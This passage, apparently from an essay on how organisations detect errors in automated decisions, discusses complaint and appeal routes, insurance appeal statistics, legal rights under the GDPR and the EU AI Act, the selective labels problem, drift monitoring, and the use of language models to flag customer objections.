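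Hirschman also argued that an easy exit can weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality may be the first to leave. In his best-known example, dissatisfied shippers in Nigeria moved their goods from the railways to lorries. The railways lost their most demanding critics, while public money cushioned the loss of income.

In the first of Kuanr and colleagues' experiments on exit, 286 business students imagined trying to book a restaurant table through a human agent, a humanlike chatbot or a plainly mechanical one. The booking failed in every case. The students then rated their intention to avoid the restaurant from 1 to 7. The averages were 5.31 for the human, 5.62 for the humanlike chatbot and 5.95 for the mechanical one.

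The differences were significant only when the students imagined booking for a wedding anniversary:

| Intention to avoid the restaurant (1–7) | Ordinary dinner | Anniversary |
|---|---|---|
| Human agent | 5.54 | 5.04 |
| Humanlike chatbot | 5.63 | 5.61 |
| Mechanical chatbot | 5.86 | 6.02 |

In Kuanr and colleagues' experiment, important occasions mostly made students more lenient towards the human and barely changed their scores for chatbots. The paper nevertheless concludes that such occasions make people harsher towards chatbots. The leniency is odd, since a spoiled anniversary is worse than a spoiled ordinary dinner. Perhaps the students gave a person credit for trying when it mattered, but the experiment did not test this.

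These findings seem to conflict with Huang's, since people were harsher after a chatbot's failure in Kuanr's experiment and milder after an AI's failure in Huang's. Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice may partly reconcile them, because people may leave more and complain less. But telling a friend about a bad holiday, as in Huang's experiment, is voice only in the loosest sense. The company may never hear of it, and the main effect is that the friend goes elsewhere too. Huang's participants were therefore less willing to encourage others to leave, while Kuanr's were more willing to leave themselves. Neither experiment measured complaints to the company.

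Another, simpler explanation is that people may be angrier when a machine wastes their time than when it makes a poor choice, and have no general preference for leaving over complaining. Huang distinguishes a service that disappoints from one that the AI is unable to deliver. The AI in Huang's scenarios booked a bad holiday, whereas Kuanr's chatbots could not book a table at all. The hospital group's software runs smoothly but gives the wrong answer, so it is more like Huang's travel planner than Kuanr's chatbots.

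Some older research suggests that automation can prompt complaints rather than silence. Huang cites studies of self-service technology in which customers tended to blame the company more and were more likely to complain when the technology failed. Kuanr and colleagues cite work by Huang and Dootson (2022) on chatbot failures that lead to aggression. A customer who shouts at a chatbot is complaining, but a manager will learn of it only if somebody reads the transcript.

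If automation does lead people to leave instead of complaining, managers learn less about what went wrong, even when they can see how many people leave. An insurer might lose about 1,000 of its 10,000 customers in a normal year, with a standard deviation of 30. It would probably not notice another 40 leaving because of a faulty pricing rule, but it would be much more likely to notice 40 letters about the rule.

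The nurse cannot leave the hospital group, because it has already turned her away. When she takes a job elsewhere, the group loses a good nurse but sees no resignation or fall in income. A benefits claimant, by contrast, usually has no other office to go to. A complaint is the only signal either of them can send, so an organisation that refuses people things cannot count on people leaving to make up for missing complaints.

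### The difference between a label and a conversation

The experiments by Bigman, Huang and Kuanr changed who or what was responsible and kept the rest of the story much the same, which is a good way to find out what people think of algorithms. But when an organisation automates, it often also replaces a telephone call with an email. The nurse may not know that software was involved, in which case her opinion of algorithms would make no difference, but she would still have lost an important chance to explain her career gap. The experiments could therefore understate how much feedback disappears, because none of their participants lost a conversation.

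Talking to a person can also make people say less. Clajus and Stricker (2026) compared human and AI communication about debt collection in an experiment with 3,514 people in eleven European countries. Participants found human contact fairer and more empathetic, but also more stigmatising. They trusted the two equally. A debtor who has lost her job might find it easier to type this into a chat window than to tell a stranger on the telephone, and the lender might learn something its staff would have missed. However, the difference in stigma does not establish that debtors disclose more to AI. Clajus and Stricker also work for PAIR Finance, a debt-collection company with an interest in the answer.

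The hospital group could test whether its own applicants say more in a conversation than by email. Over a few months, recruiters could make a short call to 500 rejected applicants chosen at random and send another 500 the usual email with an address for replies. If 20 people in the first group and five in the second explained a career gap, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The recruiters could also reread those 25 applications in light of the explanations.

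## Complaint and appeal routes

People who object to an automated decision need somewhere to send the objection. An imaginary Australian insurer uses software to decide claims for storm damage. The software checks the nearest weather station's records for the date of damage given on the claim form, and refuses the claim if winds stayed below 90 km/h. A customer wakes on a Tuesday to find tiles missing from his roof, and enters Tuesday as the date. The storm had passed before midnight on Monday, so the software refuses his $3,000 claim.

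The insurer needs to pay the claimant what it owes him and correct its form, which leads people to enter the day they found the damage when the software needs the day of the storm. It can easily pay him without noticing the problem with the form.

### One complaint, from the letter to the form

In its letter to the policyholder, the insurer writes only that his claim does not meet the policy's conditions. It gives no phone number and sends the letter from an address that accepts no replies. If it had added that the weather station recorded no strong winds on Tuesday, he would have seen the mistake at once. Instead, he assumes the insurer thinks his roof is too old.

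A policyholder finds a chatbot on his insurer's website and types that there was a storm and the insurer should have paid. The chatbot can only look up claims and take new ones, so it replies that his claim is closed. He tries twice more and gives up for the evening, and the insurer's system logs three successful status enquiries. Even if the chatbot could recognise an objection, it would need somewhere to send it.

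The next day he finds a complaint form, on which he must choose between delay, staff conduct, the amount of a payment and "other". None covers a wrong decision, so he picks "other". An analyst who counts the month's complaints by category will not see any mention of storms.

A clerk rings him, and they work out what happened within two minutes. She changes the date to Monday, the software approves the claim and he gets his money. She closes the complaint with the only code that fits, "customer supplied corrected information", which records the mistake as his. She has had two similar calls that month and suspects the form, but her screen has no field for that. Like the benefits clerk who back-dated a claim, she has helped one person, but the file shows no sign of a problem.

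Somebody has to notice that refusals of storm claims are often reversed after the date is changed, ask why, and persuade whoever is responsible for the form to reword the question. The insurer would still owe money to everyone else who had misread the old wording.

### How many people appeal and how many succeed

American health insurers must publish appeal figures, which makes them a useful test of how much an organisation can learn from appeals. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans for people in Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people. They often require prior authorisation, meaning that the insurer must approve a treatment before it happens. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests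 in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

Appeals are much rarer, and less successful, in plans that people buy for themselves on the federal website HealthCare.gov. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers claims that insurers receive after treatment. Insurers refused about 85 million claims from providers in their own networks, and customers appealed at least 262,982 of these refusals. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the refusals on appeal, but its published counts give 63%.

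| 2024 | Refusals | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Successful appeals as a share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, before treatment | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, after treatment | 85 million | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% |

The last column gives the minimum share of refusals that were wrong, if a wrong refusal means one that the insurer would reverse on appeal. For Medicare Advantage, the minimum is 9.3%, the share that insurers did reverse. Another 88.5% were never appealed, and if all of those were wrong too, the total would be 97.8%. The appeal figures alone are therefore consistent with any error rate from 9.3% to 97.8% for Medicare Advantage, and from 0.1% to 99.8% for the HealthCare.gov plans.

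The 80.7% reversal rate among appealed refusals can be applied to all refusals, which would make about 3.3 million of them wrong, only if the people who appealed were like a random sample of those refused. Appealed cases may be stronger than the rest, because a doctor who is certain that a patient needs a treatment is more likely to help with an appeal. But some patients with excellent cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can. KFF adds that a reversal may only mean that the first request lacked a document, in which case the insurer may have judged correctly on what it had.

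Between 2019 and 2024, the share of Medicare Advantage refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, while the share of appeals that succeeded stayed above 80%. If people had previously appealed only the strongest cases, the additional appeals would probably have been weaker and lowered the success rate. The continued high success rate suggests that there were many strong cases among the refusals people previously didn't appeal, though insurers may also have changed what they refused. It is much weaker evidence about the large majority of refusals that people still don't appeal.

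KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the newest figures. In 2025, the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed prior authorisation refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in HealthCare.gov plans. The 43% is not comparable with the 34% above because it covers only prior authorisation refusals. The fall from 80.7% to 67% is not evidence of a trend, because the new figures leave out smaller insurers and urgent requests.

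A success rate also depends on how carefully the insurer reviews appeals. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which does not happen in the other two markets. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages the plans to review cases more carefully the first time. A low success rate can therefore come from good decisions or from careless reviews. Among the Medicare Advantage insurers, Centene reversed more than 90% of appealed refusals in 2025 and Kaiser Permanente 40%, but nobody can tell from those two numbers which company makes better decisions.

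These figures are good evidence that an organisation can make hundreds of thousands of decisions a year that it would reverse on appeal, and that few people appeal. They are not evidence that automation reduces appeals, because none of them separates refusals by software from refusals by staff. To find its error rate, an organisation would have to check a random sample of the refusals nobody appealed.

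### Notice, reasons and a chance to correct the data

The cheapest way to improve the handling of the roof claim is to send a better letter. The insurer could write: "Software refused this claim because the weather station at the airport recorded no wind above 90 km/h on Tuesday 4 June, the date you gave us. If this is wrong, ring this number and a member of staff will look at it." The bus driver then learns that nobody has considered his case yet, which fact decided it, and which number to ring. The fact matters most, because being told only that software made the decision would not have helped him find the mistake.

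Specific reasons are harder to give when a model weighs 200 inputs and no single one determines the outcome. The insurer can rerun the model on the same claim, changing one input at a time, and tell the customer which changes would have reversed the refusal. This doesn't explain everything the model did, but it often lets the customer spot a wrong date or another person's debt. Broad categories of reasons are not much use. In HealthCare.gov insurers' reports to the government for 2024, "other" accounted for 36% of the reasons for refusing in-network claims, and administrative reasons for another 25%.

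*Regulatory Guide 271* (2020), published by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates financial firms, sets a useful standard for replies to complaints. A firm that rejects a complaint must address the issues raised, set out its findings on the important facts and refer to the information behind them, in enough detail for the customer to decide whether to take the matter further. If firms also did this when they first told customers about a decision, some people would not need to complain.

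Better still, the insurer can show people the data before the decision takes effect. When the software is about to refuse the bus driver's roof claim, the insurer sends him a message asking whether the damage happened on Tuesday, since there was no storm that day. He corrects the date and the insurer pays him. Only refusals need this step, so it doesn't delay claims the software is ready to approve.

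When a member of an Australian pension fund dies, a person who disagrees with how the fund proposes to share out the death benefit has 28 days to object. ASIC counts the objection as a complaint even though the fund has not yet paid anyone. Delaying payment makes sense because money paid to the wrong person is hard to recover. A delay would make equal sense before an organisation stops somebody's benefits or closes their bank account.

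Showing people their data has limits. A dishonest customer could look up a windy day and change the date to match, so the insurer should keep the original answer and perhaps ask for photographs. More importantly, people can't fix a wrong rule by correcting their data. The self-employed decorator could have confirmed that her December income was accurate and still been refused.

A customer who complains about an automated decision needs to reach a member of staff who has the power to depart from the rule. ASIC requires firms to give the relevant staff enough authority to resolve complaints, including authority over payments. At an insurer that uses weather station records to decide storm claims, for example, a clerk could be allowed to approve claims up to $5,000 without asking anyone, whatever the station recorded. The clerk also needs a button on the screen marked "this may affect other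 customers", and a box for explaining why.

### Recording complaints and looking for the cause

ASIC's guide, RG 271, covers what happens after someone submits a complaint, and has applied to complaints since 5 October 2021. ASIC released an amended version shortly before that date, and its *Summary of changes to RG 271* (2021) describes the changes as mostly clarifications.

The guide takes its broad definition of a complaint from an Australian and New Zealand standard. A complaint is an expression of dissatisfaction made to or about an organisation, concerning its products, services, staff or complaint handling, where the person explicitly or implicitly expects a response or the law requires one. The customer does not have to put it in writing or call it a complaint. ASIC tells firms not to relabel a complaint as "feedback" or an "inquiry" merely because the customer made it aloud, the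 firm thinks it has no merit, or a goodwill payment has settled it. Posts on the firm's own social media pages count if the firm can identify and contact the author.

Under this definition, the bus driver complained when he first typed to the chatbot that the insurer should have paid. The insurer had a duty to deal with the complaint from then on, even if he never found the right form and nobody referred him to a complaints team. ASIC expects the insurer to acknowledge the complaint within one business day and generally requires a final written reply within 30 days.

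The firm must record each complaint and track its progress. When it closes a complaint, it should record the outcome, the remedy and any compensation. These entries would not reveal the problem with the storm insurer's form, because they would show only a satisfied customer and a payment of $3,000. But ASIC also wants reports to senior management and the board to cover the underlying causes of complaints, so the firm has to record those too.

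ASIC calls a problem systemic if it affects, or could affect, more than one consumer, so one complaint can be enough to start an investigation. Its examples include a computer fault that miscalculates interest and a weakness in a procedure that is liable to recur. Firms must encourage and enable staff to report possible systemic issues in individual complaints. They must also analyse complaint data regularly, pass possible issues promptly to people who can investigate, and report the findings internally.

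At the storm insurer, an analyst receives the clerk's note and searches two years of complaints for refusals that staff reversed after changing a date. She finds 14. She then searches all the claims, including those that nobody complained about. In 900 of the 6,000 refused storm claims, winds had exceeded 90 km/h on the day before the date the customer gave. Staff contact all 900 customers and learn that 720 had entered the day they found the damage. With these invented numbers, a 2% complaint rate among the 720 would produce about 14 complaints over the two years, or roughly one every seven weeks.

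The analyst has to search for the cause of the error, not for cases that merely resemble the first one. A search for missing roof tiles would have missed people whose fences blew down, while a review of all 6,000 refusals would have taken more than six times as long. ASIC expects a firm that confirms a systemic issue to identify the affected customers promptly and put things right for them. This is the only part of the complaint system that helps the 706 people who never complained.

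ASIC's definition of a complaint leaves out some useful information. It excludes survey answers where the person expects no response, and reports meant only to draw the firm's attention to something, such as a damaged cash machine. If the bus driver had been paid and then written, "No need to reply, but your form is confusing," the insurer would not have had to treat that as a complaint. A sensible firm would still record it, because it is what the analyst needs to know.

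Firms may also fail to follow the rules. When ASIC issued the guide, it said that many firms had the basics in place but needed to make more progress in capturing, tracking and analysing complaint data. ASIC recommends regular checks on whether staff are recording complaints, and annual compliance audits for all but the firms with very few complaints. Without such checks, a fall in recorded complaints could mean only that staff have stopped recording them.

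### What the law requires

Few organisations are legally bound by anything as thorough as ASIC's guide, which covers only financial firms in Australia. More general laws mostly give rights to the individual who receives a decision.

| Law | What the organisation must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Offer human review and a chance to contest many decisions made solely by automated means | Since May 2018 |
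| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Inform people about significant automated decisions, let them respond and provide human review | Since February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Explain, on request, the part a high-risk system played in a decision and the decision's main elements | Since August 2026, with some doubt |
| Australian Privacy Act amendments | Describe automated decisions in a privacy policy | From 10 December 2026 |
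| EU AI Act, Article 26(11) | Tell people that a high-risk system is making decisions about them or helping to | From 2 December 2027 |

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect. An organisation may make them where a contract requires it, where the person has explicitly consented or where a law allows it. In the first two cases, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Because of the word "solely", an organisation could avoid the restriction by having an employee click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

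Britain's 2025 Act replaced the UK version of Article 22. Organisations now have more freedom to automate decisions that don't use sensitive data, such as health records, but they must provide safeguards similar to the old ones. The Act treats a decision as solely automated when it involves no meaningful human involvement, which should include decisions that an employee merely clicks to approve. Since June 2026, organisations have also had to make it easy for people to complain about how they handle personal data, for example by providing an electronic form, and to acknowledge each complaint within 30 days.

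The EU's AI Act reaches further because it covers decisions in which software only assists. Articles 26(11) and 86 apply to uses listed in an annex, including many in employment, education and credit. These duties were to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July. The amendment postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems in Chapter III of the Act, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products.

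Article 26(11) is in Chapter III, so it is postponed with that chapter until December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* points out that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 has not changed. On that reading, people can already ask for an explanation under Article 86. However, the rules on which systems count as high-risk are also in Chapter III, so a deployer could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027. An employer that uses software to reject applicants would be wise to answer their requests now, but if it refuses, an applicant cannot be sure of winning a challenge.

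Australia's new rules are weaker. From 10 December 2026, an organisation covered by the Privacy Act must state in its privacy policy the kinds of significant decisions its software makes or substantially helps to make, and the kinds of personal information the software uses. It does not have to tell the bus driver that software refused his claim, and the rules give him no right to an explanation or a human review. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) protects him better than these rules do.

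None of the rights in the table requires an organisation to look for other people affected by the same fault or to change the rule that caused it.

### The people who complain least

Even when a complaint system is well run, some people are less likely to use it than others. Suppose the storm software also wrongly refuses a claim from a warehouse worker whose damaged fence will cost $400 to repair. The insurer's helpline is open while she is at work and cannot make calls. Her English is good enough for her job but not for reading an insurance policy, and in the past she has found that arguing with officials makes things worse. A retired man with free mornings and a $3,000 claim has more time and much more reason to persist.

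Many people don't know their appeal rights. In KFF's 2023 survey of Americans with health insurance, 40% believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, 9% believed they did not, and 51% were unsure. Only 34% of people with Marketplace plans knew of the right, compared with 58% of those with Medicare. Of the people who reported a problem with their insurance in the past year, one in ten had filed a formal appeal. These figures don't show how often language or lack of time kept people from appealing.

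When some groups complain less often than others, complaints can mislead an organisation about whom it is harming. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 100 customers in one group, of whom 10% complain, and 300 in another, of whom 2% complain. It receives ten complaints from the first group and six from the second. If it goes by complaints, it will fix the first group's problem first, although the second group has suffered three times as many errors.

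Under ASIC's guide, complaining must be free, and firms should accept complaints by phone and in person, because requiring them in writing can put people off. Firms should also offer translation, train staff to notice who needs help, and let relatives, financial counsellors or members of parliament complain on someone's behalf. These measures make complaining easier, but the warehouse worker still has to start the process. So does a Medicare Advantage patient, whose case goes to the independent reviewer only after a first appeal has failed. If somebody else with the warehouse worker's problem complains and the complaint is upheld, the search that follows can find her without any effort on her part.

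### Ombudsmen, unions, courts and the press

When the insurer rejects a complaint, the customer can take it to an outside body. In Australia this is the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), an ombudsman service that most financial firms have to join. Because AFCA sees complaints about many firms, it can notice patterns that a single customer would miss. If it considers an issue systemic, it must report it to a regulator within 15 days. This could force the storm insurer to look at its form even if nobody at the company had taken an interest.

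But AFCA depends on complaints that the firm has failed to settle, so an insurer that promptly pays everyone who objects may never come to its attention, even if it leaves the form unchanged for years. Few cases reach external appeal. HealthCare.gov customers took at least 5,881 claims to that stage in 2024, which KFF puts at 4% of the refusals that insurers had upheld internally. That is about one appeal for every 14,500 in-network refusals.

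Unions can compare many members' experiences and pay for a lawyer, which isolated individuals can't do. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of several drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged them for fraud. The App Drivers and Couriers Union, a British union, had backed the drivers. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that in some of the cases their involvement was little more than symbolic, and applied Article 22 of the GDPR.

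Courts can compel an organisation to act when nobody inside it wants to, but they are slow. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, traces six American systems and argues that an effective appeal procedure is the only built-in way to reverse such a system's course, and that without one the pressure must come from outside, through a court, new legislation or a public scandal. Michigan's unemployment agency switched on its fraud-detection system, MiDAS, with a single administrative decision. The system falsely accused tens of thousands of people, and reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement. Dedyaev chose the six cases to study how such systems change and does not claim they are representative, so we can't infer from them how often an internal appeal would have been enough.

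Journalists can move faster than courts, as YouTube's creators found when they sought press attention for their lost advertising. But reporters are unlikely to cover a confusing date on an insurance form until somebody has shown that it affected 720 people. Customers may discover this by comparing refusals in an online group. ASIC does not expect firms to look for complaints on social media accounts they don't control, but the storm insurer could read its customers' posts there, log them with the other complaints and run the same search.

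## What the system records about its errors, and how sampling finds the rest

Even if nobody complains about a refusal, the organisation usually has its own record of it, because most automated systems keep a decision log with an entry for each decision. When the imaginary lender refused the self-employed decorator, its log might have recorded her application number, the time, the version of the model, everything she entered on the form, her score of 540, the cut-off of 600 and a code for "insufficient income". Few loan officers write down that much. The entry is also accurate, unlike the file of the benefits clerk who back-dated a late claim out of kindness.

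### What the log leaves out

The log contains only what the lender asked about. It includes the decorator's December income because the form had a box for the latest month, but not her income for the year, the bank statements she could have sent or her anger at the email. An auditor who opens her entry will find accurate data, a correctly applied rule and a refusal. They will find the same in the entries for everyone else the rule wrongly refused, and for people who can't afford a loan.

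When a log omits a field, two very different people can look identical in it. Caetano and colleagues describe NarxCare, an American system that hospitals and pharmacies use to find patients who may be hiding an opioid addiction by getting painkillers from several doctors. Cancer patients also see several doctors. A media report that Caetano and colleagues cite mentioned a study in which cancer patients made up 20% of the people the system wrongly flagged, and neither patients nor doctors knew whether the software made any allowance for them. An auditor can't make that allowance afterwards if the log records the number of doctors but not the diagnosis.

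An auditor also cannot compare the software with other decision-makers. In the benefits office, a supervisor could spot a clerk who rejected far more claims than the others. The lender's software applies the same income rule at every hour and in every town, so no part of the log stands out. If the lender sorted its refusals by type of applicant, it would find that it refuses more self-employed people than employees. But it probably expected that, because irregular earnings do carry some risk.

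The most useful evidence about a loan is whether the borrower repays it, but it arrives late. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a business that takes on 100 customers with an average 5% chance of default over the next 12 months. If its model is accurate, about five will default, but the business can't count them until the year is over. By the time the imaginary lender can judge the loans it made in January, it has decided another 120,000 applications.

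### Loans that nobody made

Even after a year, the lender can't know whether the decorator would have repaid a loan, because it never gave her one. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which an organisation's own decisions determine which outcomes it sees. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return for trial only if the judge releases him.

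Selective labels make some errors much harder to detect than others. Suppose that correct decisions on 10,000 applications would produce 6,000 loans, of which 300 end in default. The table shows what happens if the lender wrongly approves 200 applications or wrongly rejects 200.

| | Loans | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 6,000 | 300 | 5.0% |
| 200 good applicants wrongly refused | 5,800 | 300 | 5.2% |
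| 200 future defaulters wrongly approved | 6,200 | 500 | 8.1% |

Any manager would notice a default rate of 8.1%. The rise to 5.2% is harder to notice because it is smaller than the standard deviation due to chance, which is about 0.3 percentage points on this many loans. If she did notice it, she might well conclude that the lender was being too generous and raise the cut-off, which would turn away more people like the decorator. The fall from 6,000 loans to 5,800 is easier to detect if she knows there should have been 6,000. But if the lender has just introduced the software, she will expect the number to change and may assume the extra refusals are prudent.

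A lender can observe defaults but not wrongful refusals. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that defaults mostly hurt the lender, while wrongful refusals mostly hurt the applicant. D'Amour encountered the problem as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. When an algorithm recommended refusing someone a loan officer had approved, he could check whether that person had repaid. When it recommended approving someone the officer had refused, he had no repayment record to check.

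Public agencies have a similar blind spot. Dedyaev argues that they can easily count the money a fraud-detection system saves and the violations it finds, and can use both figures in the next budget. The harm that a more supportive system prevents is much harder to present. An agency that judges its software by what it can count will therefore tend to make the software stricter.

When people make the decisions, their disagreements supply some of the missing outcomes. Suppose a lender randomly assigns applications to a generous loan officer, who approves 70 in every 100, and a strict one, who approves 60. The generous officer's extra loans show whether people the strict officer would have refused repay. To test an algorithm, the lender can have it pick the best 60 of the generous officer's 70 borrowers and compare their defaults with those of the strict officer's 60. Lakkaraju and colleagues'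 method relies on such differences between decision-makers. If a single piece of software replaces both officers, the lender no longer has these differences to learn from.

Agreement between decision-makers can also be informative. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes adding to the data in cases that experts decide consistently, which is reasonable where their consistency is a sign that they are right. But experts can agree and be wrong, as when the Dutch officials agreed that female students could sew their own clothes. Software is consistent whether it is right or wrong, so its consistency is not evidence of correctness.

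### Trying two rules at once

Suppose the lender's developers suspect the income rule is flawed and write a new one that uses average income over a year. They collect the extra income figures and rerun last month's applications. The new rule approves everyone the old one approved, plus 220 of the 4,200 people it refused. The new rule could make anywhere from 220 fewer mistakes than the old one, if all 220 would have repaid, to 220 more, if all would have defaulted, and the log can't be used to narrow that range.

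D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who show that a randomised trial of two live decision systems reveals the difference between their error rates even though many outcomes stay hidden. If a lender randomly assigns 5,000 applicants to each rule, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would repay a loan. The lender doesn't know that number, but whichever rule produces more repaid loans must be refusing fewer of these people.

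| 5,000 applicants each | Loans | Defaults | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest month's income | 2,900 | 150 | 2,750 |
| Average income over a year | 3,010 | 160 | 2,850 |

With these invented results, the new rule refuses 100 fewer people who would have repaid and approves ten more who default. The lender can decide whether 100 good loans are worth ten bad ones. Chance alone would typically shift the difference in repaid loans by about 50, so the lender should run the trial for several months, and it will still need to wait for the repayments. Ben-Michael and colleagues studied systems in which a person makes the final decision, with or without advice from an algorithm, but the subtraction works the same way for two automated rules.

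The trial compares two rules, so it can't measure the mistakes they share. If both rules wrongly refuse everyone who has recently changed address, the lender will see equally low numbers of repaid loans. The trial also requires someone to suspect the income rule beforehand.

### Why drift monitoring misses an old mistake

Lenders don't want to wait a year to find out whether a model still works, so many watch for drift, a change over time in the people who apply or in the scores they receive. They compare the mix of applicants today with the mix when developers built the model. If the mix has changed a lot, the model may no longer suit the current applicants.

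The usual measure is the population stability index, which du Pisanie and colleagues call "something of an industry standard". An analyst sorts applicants into groups, for instance by income or type of work, and adds up one term for each group:

PSI = sum of (share now − share then) × ln(share now ÷ share then)

Suppose self-employed people made up 20% of applicants when developers built the model and make up 30% now. Their term is 0.10 × ln(1.5), or about 0.041. The share of all other applicants has fallen from 80% to 70%, which adds −0.10 × ln(0.875), or about 0.013, for a total of 0.054. Under a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. The analyst would therefore do nothing, even though the share of self-employed applicants has grown by half.

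A conventional statistical test would give the opposite result. With 10,000 applicants, a rise from 20% to 30% is 25 standard deviations, far more than chance would plausibly produce. But the test would also flag a rise from 20% to 21%, which hardly matters. Du Pisanie and colleagues acknowledge that the rules of thumb have little statistical justification and that large samples make significance tests too sensitive. They suggest measures of the size of a change as a better guide.

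Drift monitoring catches sudden faults well. If an update to the website starts storing weekly pay as monthly pay, most applicants will drop into the lowest income groups and the index will jump within days. But it can't show why the figures moved. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. A new company enters the market and checks everyone's credit for its advertising. Every applicant now has an extra enquiry and looks riskier, but nobody's finances have changed. The decorator's December income is a similarly unreliable measure of what she can afford. If the index rises every January because self-employed people earn less over Christmas, an analyst may learn to ignore it.

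The index also can't detect a model that was wrong from the beginning. If self-employed people were 20% of applicants when the lender built the model and are 20% today, each term is zero, whether the lender treats them well or refuses them all. Du Pisanie and colleagues state that these measures detect changes in the applicants and don't examine the effect on the model's predictions. A lender that reports a stable index to its managers is telling them only that this year's applicants resemble those of the comparison year. If its income rule was already turning away good borrowers that year, the index won't reveal it.

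### The case that software is easier to examine

Human decisions are hard to examine too. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) that algorithms should make discrimination easier to prove, given the right rules on record-keeping. A manager accused of favouring men may lie about his reasons or not know them. They call human cognition "the ultimate 'black box,' even to ourselves" (quoted by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school).

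In one hypothetical case, a real estate company has hired fewer women than men. Its lawyers say it values work experience, and a rejected applicant's lawyers say this is an excuse. If managers formed a general impression of each candidate, a court may never find out whether it is. If an algorithm ranked the candidates, experts can change an applicant's sex, keep everything else the same and see whether the ranking changes. They can also examine what its developers trained it to predict. In this case, the company trained it to predict an employee's first-year sales, which put women at a disadvantage. Predicting sales over two years would not have done so, and would have cost the company little.

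Kleinberg and colleagues accept that nobody can work out what an algorithm will do just by reading its code. Somebody has to run it, but software is easier to retest than a person. In a morning, the lender can change one input and rerun its model on all 4,200 refusals. A loan officer would take months to reconsider them, and would remember some of her earlier answers. Where staff can override the software, the system can also log each override.

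Researchers can experiment on the behaviour of human decision-makers, so it is a slight overstatement to call this impossible. They have sent employers similar résumés under different names, and Chicago Booth reports that those with white-sounding names received 50% more calls for interview than those with African American-sounding names. The experiment was very informative, but it measured an average across many employers and can't establish why one manager rejected one applicant. An expert with access to an algorithm can often establish why it rejected a particular applicant.

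These advantages depend on what the organisation keeps. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require organisations to store every component of an algorithm, including the training data, and make them available for examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. A lender that overwrites its model every month can't rerun the decorator's application on the version that refused her. In *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (2020), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues again argue that algorithms demand a precision that human decisions usually lack, but concede that algorithms can increase the risk of discrimination as organisations use them today.

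Discrimination is also a favourable case for this argument, because an investigator already knows which characteristics to test. The lender had no list that included low earnings in December. A model with 200 inputs has 19,900 pairs to vary, and a fault may lie in something that isn't an input. An experiment on the model can show that the decision to refuse the decorator depended on her latest month's income, but someone who understands self-employment has to recognise that this is a mistake.

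Access to the algorithm doesn't supply missing outcomes either. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research on pre-trial release in New York, which found that an algorithm could in principle allow courts to jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. To reach such a figure, researchers have to estimate how defendants would have behaved if judges hadn't jailed them, which they can't observe by examining the algorithm.

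### Software that reads what customers write

Organisations that automate customer contact often keep full transcripts, whereas most of what people say to a clerk at a counter is soon lost. Until recently, nobody could read all the transcripts. The storm insurer logged the bus driver's attempts to object as three successful status enquiries, and staff could have discovered the error only by opening the transcript. A language model can now read every transcript and flag those in which someone seems to dispute a decision, even if the customer never uses the word "complaint".

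Suppose the insurer's customers have 20,000 conversations a month with its chatbot, and 200 of them contain an objection. A model that catches 90% of the objections will flag 180 of them. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 19,800 conversations, that adds 396 false alarms. Fewer than a third of the 576 flagged conversations are then real objections. Staff who spend three minutes on each flagged conversation can review them all in about 29 hours, while reading all 20,000 would take 1,000 hours.

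The 90% and 2% figures are invented, and an insurer shouldn't borrow such figures from another company, whose customers may write in a different language or complain more bluntly. The insurer can easily count false alarms, because staff will read the flagged conversations anyway. Missed objections are harder to count. One check is to take customers who later appealed and won, and see how many of their first conversations with the chatbot the model flags. This will probably overstate how many objections the model catches, because people who persist with an appeal tend to have objected more clearly than a customer who wrote "ok thanks, I suppose that's that".

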